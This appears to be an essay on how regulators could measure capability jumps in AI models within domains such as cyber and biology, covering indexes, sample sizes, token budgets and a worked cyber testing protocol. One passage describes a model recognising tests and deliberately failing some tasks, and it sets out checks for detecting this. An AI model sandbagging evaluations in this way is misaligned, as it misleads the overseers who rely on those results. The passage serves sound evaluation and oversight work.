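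This is the main difference from cyber, where testers can easily repeat a complete simulated attack until they have a reliable success rate. Biology has no equally easy test of a complete project, so the lack of a visible jump there is weaker evidence than the visible jump in exploit development. Cyber also may not always move faster than biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the known software flaws in one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the two models were roughly equal on Anthropic's other cyber tests. The graders' estimate of the time biologists saved nearly doubled from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2.

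## What limits by domain demand of measurement

A limit on gains in cyber or biology depends on reliable tests, and the results so far show that these tests can easily mislead. Some relied on ten attempts, some had few tasks left that were hard for the models, and the laboratory trial was published after much stronger models had come out.

To apply a limit to a domain, testers need a unit for measuring gains in capability and enough tasks to tell a real gain from luck. The tasks have to be hard enough to show the gain, and the testers have to get the model to show its full ability. Someone also has to decide which skills to score separately.

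### Which unit to use

Gregory Lewis's objection that capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which every point is worth the same, applies to every candidate unit. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, he traces this to two gaps in any measurement. One is between a test score and the skill it is meant to reflect, such as solving maths questions. The other is between that skill and what people care about, such as being good at maths. A ranking is usually still correct despite both gaps, but the size of a difference is correct only if the score matches the skill, and the skill matches what people care about, almost exactly.

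Index points have the same problem. In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes between capability and scores. Lewis notes that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fits the data about equally well. With the straight line, a rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark is the same gain as a rise from 85% to 95%, but with the S-shaped curve, the second gain is about three times the first. The same test results could therefore put a developer within a limit under one assumption and over it under the other.

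A change in the mix of tests can also affect the measured gain. Lewis points out that if an index adds many hard coding benchmarks, a model strong at coding will rise above the earlier trend partly because the index now tests more coding. He suspects this explains some of the apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. Scoring both models on the same tests avoids this problem for a step limit.

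Task length is easier to understand. For example, a regulator could allow the time horizon in a domain to double once between full tests. If every human timing is too long by the same factor, the ratio between two models' horizons is still right, even though both horizons are wrong. But the errors may not be uniform. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human timings come from a very small and biased sample. In cyber, AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. If the estimates are worst for the longest tasks, they distort the newest models' horizons most.

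A doubling of task length may also be a smaller step than it sounds. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. On METR's tasks, the share solved rises by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon.

Months ahead of trend is the unit that best fits the purpose of a step limit, because it estimates how much preparation time people have lost. But the number of months depends on how steep the trend is. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A model five points above the line is four months ahead if the trend is 15 points a year, but only about two months if the trend is 1.9 times as steep. A limit measured in months therefore loosens as progress speeds up,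 unless the regulator fixes the trend line when the rule begins.

None of these units measures how useful a model is in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam claims in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task AI can handle in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

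Lewis advises breaking hard questions about capability into specifics and arguing those "in their native currency". For cyber, that could mean the share of known flaws a model can exploit, or the cost of one complete simulated attack. He also grants that people can often rank gaps roughly by size without an interval scale, and a step limit may not need much more than that. If the last five models each gained between 4 and 7 points on a fixed set of hacking tasks and the next one gains 26, testers can call the step unusually large without knowing exactly how much capability a point represents.

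### How Epoch builds its cyber index

Scoring a domain requires many tests from that domain, and the general ECI has almost none in cyber. Epoch AI therefore builds the Cyber ECI in two stages. It first adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general pool and fits all the benchmarks together, using an older, non-Bayesian version of its method, to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and slope. It then re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber results alone, as it does for its other single-field indexes.

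To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch repeats the calculation 2,000 times, redrawing every model's cyber results ten times for each of 200 versions of the benchmark values. For a model with eight results, each redraw picks eight times at random from those results, so one benchmark may count twice and another not at all. The interval covers the middle 90% of the 2,000 estimates. If a model's lead comes from only a few benchmarks, the estimate changes a lot between draws and the interval is wide.

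The index combines results that were measured in different ways. In Epoch AI's June 2026 edition, some benchmarks used a model's average success on a single attempt, while others counted a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts worked. Epoch also had to estimate the highest possible score on some tests. ExploitGym's developers thought that a model could fully exploit only 60% to 70% of the flaws included in the test, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score.

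The more serious limitation for a step limit is that Epoch AI scales its domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. The indexes can show a one-off jump in a domain, but not that one domain has been improving faster than the rest for years.

The ECI formula shows how this happens. Imagine that cyber skill, K, always rises by two units when general capability, C, rises by one. A cyber benchmark with slope *a* and difficulty *D* on the cyber scale then has the predicted score

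σ(a(K − D)) = σ(a(2C − D)) = σ(2a(C − D/2)).

The right-hand side is an ordinary ECI curve with twice the slope. The joint fit can therefore match the scores perfectly by giving cyber benchmarks steep slopes. These slopes absorb the faster growth, so the Cyber ECI equals the general ECI for every model.

A sudden departure from the pattern does show up in the Cyber ECI. If a new model gains 4 points of general capability, the pattern predicts a gain of 8 units in cyber. If the model gains 18 units instead, the extra 10 add 5 points, so the Cyber ECI rises by 9 while the general ECI rises by 4.

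A limit on the Cyber ECI would catch a sudden jump in cyber skill but would let it rise at twice the general rate indefinitely. Regulators could cover that gap with a second measure that has its own fixed scale, such as AISI's cyber time horizon. AISI measures this in minutes of expert time, so it could see that the horizon was doubling faster than before.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Even with a good unit, a model can score higher than its predecessor by luck. Take a model that can solve 40% of the tasks in a domain and a successor that can solve 50%. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The second figure is the power of the test. The number of tasks that each model needs is roughly

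n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In this example, n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

CyberGym and ExploitGym have enough tasks for testers to detect modest gains in cyber capability. Cybench has only 40, so if a model solved 40% of them, testers could reliably detect an improvement only if its successor solved about 70%.

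The 385 tasks also have to be independent. Running each task several times gives a better estimate for those particular tasks, but says less about the domain as a whole. If *m* tasks have *k* runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ, the results are worth about

mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten runs of each Cybench task make 400 results, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only about 73.

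Whole attacks take so long that testers usually run only a few attempts. On AISI's 32-step range, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the April version of Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). Reliably detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60% would take about 40 attempts per model. By contrast, the gap between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten attempts, has a p-value of about 0.01.

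Even the count of successes can vary between sources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, citing OpenAI's report for GPT-5.5, gives 2 successes in 10, while AISI gives 3. The paper notes that 2 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

Setting a separate limit for each domain also makes false alarms more likely, because each extra test is another chance for one. If a regulator tests eight domains and accepts a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, even if the new model is no better at anything. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by eight. That brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but it raises the number of tasks needed in each domain from 385 to about 630.

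Testing both models on the same tasks saves much of that work. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only the new model solves and *c* the share that only the old one solves, so that the gain, *d*, is b − c. The number of tasks is then about

n = 7.85 × (b + c − d²) / d².

If the two models' successes were unrelated, *b* would be 0.30 and *c* would be 0.20, and the testers would again need 385 tasks. In practice, models tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones. If *b* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.05, the gain is still 10 points, but the testers need only about 150 tasks, or about 240 after the correction for eight domains.

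### Weighing false alarms against missed jumps

The usual 5% significance level and 80% power treat a false alarm as four times as bad as a missed discovery. A safety rule should probably treat the missed discovery as worse, because missing a jump in a dangerous capability could put a dangerous model in public hands, while a false alarm means some extra testing and perhaps a few weeks' delay.

A regulator can put this into a simple rule. If *p* is the probability that the model has exceeded the limit, M the cost of missing that and F the cost of a false alarm, it makes sense to hold the model for more tests when

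p × M > (1 − p) × F.

If a missed jump is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the regulator should hold the model whenever *p* is above about 1%. The regulator would have to guess this ratio, but using the conventional 5% level also involves a guess about it.

With 100 tasks for each model and no matching between the two sets, the conventional test would miss a rise from 40% to 50% about 70% of the time. Testers who looked only for increases and accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm would miss it 28% of the time. Across eight domains, though, this looser test would produce at least one false alarm for 83% of harmless models. It would work as a quick first screen to decide which domains need closer study, but a positive result would not justify blocking a release.

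Conventional tests start from the assumption that the new model is no better, so a developer who runs too few tasks is likely to find no significant gain and pass. A safer rule would put the burden of proof on the developer to show that the gain is below the limit. A small or careless test would then leave too much uncertainty for the model to pass, so the developer would have a reason to run a bigger one.

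### How saturation hides a jump

More runs can't help if the tasks are too easy, as METR found with Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. METR put the time horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans about 2.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months, so no one could have applied a rule that allowed one doubling per model.

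The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already fragile. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task could have changed it from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Adding longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can spare a month.

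METR extended its tests with longer tasks in a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in giving GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about one working week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The longer tasks should make comparisons possible again for a while, but a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow about tenfold in a year.

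Once a model succeeds every time, testers can also measure its cost and running time. GPT-6 Astra and its successor both reached 100% on AISI's Zero Energy range but still differed on these two measures. Both depend partly on prices and hardware, so testers would need to run the two models under the same conditions.

### How weak elicitation hides a jump

A low score may also mean that the testers didn't give the model enough time, tools or computing budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments in which AISI and Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach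 30% at 50 million.

The budget affects the measured gain between models as well as each model's score, because newer models made better use of the extra budget. The table shows an invented case in which each doubling of the budget adds 2 points to the old model's score and 5 points to the new one's.

| Token budget per task | Old model | New model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
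| 10 million | 24% | 32% | 8 points |
| 100 million | 31% | 49% | 18 points |

With a limit of 10 points, the new model would pass at the two smaller budgets and fail at the largest. Only the result in the last row would matter to an attacker with the largest budget.

There is some disagreement about how far extra tokens keep raising scores. AISI found that the latest models scored even higher with 100 million tokens or more. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period it examined. The benefit seems to depend on the domain. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. On a set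 of medical questions, all the models reached their best scores within the standard budget. A small budget is therefore more likely to hide a jump in cyber than in written biology.

Giving models a large token budget can make the tests saturate again. AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap keeps scores comparable over the years but understates what the newest models can do. Testers need harder tasks before they can use a realistic budget and still measure a gain.

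AISI describes a method from Irregular for choosing the budget, which tracks the cost per success: the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. This cost is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that won't succeed. A successful attack is cheapest at the lowest point, but that point doesn't measure the model's maximum ability, so a regulator worried about wealthy attackers should test at larger budgets.

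Better elicitation can also look like a jump. If testers give the new model better tools than its predecessor had, part of the gain comes from the tools. They should rerun the old model with the new tools, so developers have to keep old models available.

Scores can also be misleading if a model recognises a test and does worse on purpose. If a model could solve 50% of the tasks but recognised a fifth of those as tests and deliberately failed them, it would score 40%. A predecessor that could solve only 40% would get the same score, so the results would show no gain. Running more tasks would reduce the random error in the score but would not correct this bias.

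Testers can check whether a model underperforms when it recognizes a test by comparing its scores on obvious tests with its scores on tasks that look like ordinary work. They can also read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If a small amount of training produces a large improvement, the model probably had the skill already, although it might instead have learned quickly. No single check is conclusive, so a safety margin should allow for scores that understate the model's ability.

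### Where to stop dividing a domain

Scoring flaw-finding and exploit-building separately would reveal a jump in one that a combined score could hide. Exploit-building could be split again, into attacks on browsers, operating systems and web applications, but the splitting has to stop at some point because every part needs its own tasks. Eight domains with three skills each require 24 comparisons. If each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%, and correcting for this raises the number of tasks needed to about 750 for each skill.

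One reasonable approach is to measure the steps a harmful project requires. For both cyber and biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies together the chances of success at each required stage.

If the five stages of an attack succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time. If a new model raises the fourth probability from 0.1 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the attack succeeds 26% of the time. The average across the stages rises only from 70% to 78%, but the attack becomes five times as likely to succeed.

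Where an attacker has several routes to the same point, separate scores are less useful. The paper gives the example of getting into a network, which an attacker can do by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw. The chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_vuln).

Suppose a model can break into a system by tricking someone, which works 30% of the time, or by exploiting a flaw, which works 20% of the time. If the two methods succeed independently, at least one works 44% of the time. Raising the success rate for exploiting a flaw to 60% brings the total to 72%, so a threefold gain in one skill makes entry only about 1.6 times as likely. Testers could score the whole entry stage and let the model choose its route.

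This approach also gives domain limits a more meaningful unit than index points. A regulator could cap how many times more likely a specific harmful project becomes. The estimate would be rough, because the chances are hard to measure and attackers start with different skills. A team with its own exploit writer, for example, gains little from a model's exploits but a great deal from better planning. The calculation should therefore cover at least one novice and one expert attacker.

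Some essential steps in automated AI research are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A research index made up of coding tasks could rise for years while the judgement needed for such design work stayed poor. If that judgement then improved suddenly, research could speed up a great deal while the index changed only slightly. Testers should score this judgement separately, even though people have to do the marking.

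### Hazards that nobody lists

Domain limits can't cover a hazard that nobody tests for, which is why the invented Persuader model passed them. Existing benchmarks can help a little. For each new model, a developer could compare the score on every available test with the score that the model's overall capability predicts, and publish the largest gaps. Some gaps will be due to chance. If results on Epoch's 59 general benchmarks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be about 95%. The likelihood of false alarms is a further reason to respond to jumps in unlisted skills with a review.

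That only covers skills for which a test exists. To find others, developers could set aside part of each testing period for specialists from different fields to explore the model without a fixed list. They could also release it to small groups before the public. Reports of misuse would also show where a new limit might be needed, but only after some harm had happened.

An overall measure is still useful as a backstop. A large rise in the ECI or a large fall in perplexity is a good reason to search more widely, even if every listed domain is within its limit.

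### A worked protocol for cyber

The following protocol uses invented figures to show how these pieces could fit together for one domain.

1. The testers take as their baseline the last model they examined thoroughly.
2. They name three steps that the attack they fear could not do without: finding a flaw, building a working exploit, and moving from the first computer to the rest of the network.
3. They prepare 200 private tasks for each step and write down the limit, the scoring, the tools and the token budget before they see any results. The limit is a gain of 15 percentage points in any one step, because defenders had coped with earlier gains of that size.
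4. They check that the old model fails enough tasks to leave room for improvement. They also double the budget on a sample of tasks. If the new model's score rises sharply, they increase the budget for both models.
5. They remove the new model's refusals, train a copy on similar tasks to look for hidden skill, and use the stronger version for the comparison.
6. They run both models on all 600 tasks and calculate a 90% interval for each gain.

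The interval is roughly

d ± 1.645 × √((b + c − d²) / n),

where *d* is the gain, *b* and *c* are the shares of tasks that only the new or only the old model solves, and *n* is 200.

| Step | Old model | New model | Only new solves | Only old solves | Gain | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 50% | 54% | 12% | 8% | 4 points | −1 to 9 |
| Building an exploit | 30% | 56% | 30% | 4% | 26 points | 20 to 32 |
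| Moving through the network | 40% | 52% | 18% | 6% | 12 points | 6 to 18 |

The model passes a step if the whole interval is below 15 points and fails if the whole interval is above. If the interval includes 15, the step needs more testing. Here the model passes on finding flaws and fails on building exploits. The result for moving through the network is unclear. With a gain of 12 points, the testers would need about 680 tasks, not 200, to show that the gain is below the limit.

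With a single cyber score, the model would have passed, because its average gain is 14 points. But if the three steps in the table are the whole attack, and their success rates can be multiplied, its chance of completing the attack has risen from 6% to nearly 16%.

The model has to pass every step to be cleared. This keeps the chance of clearing a model that is over the limit at no more than about 5%, however many steps the testers add, but a longer list makes them more likely to hold up a harmless model.

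The computing cost is manageable. Testing two models once on each of 600 tasks takes 1,200 attempts. AISI reported an average cost of around $10 per attempt at 50 million tokens, and even at $100 per attempt the full comparison would cost $120,000. Writing 600 realistic tasks and keeping them secret would probably cost far more.

Because the model failed the exploit-building check, only approved defenders can use it until the company has built safeguards against misuse. Meanwhile, the testers run more network tasks and try complete attacks on a cyber range. The new model becomes the baseline only when that work is finished. If it became the baseline sooner, its successor could gain up to another 15 points in exploit-building before anyone had dealt with the first 26.
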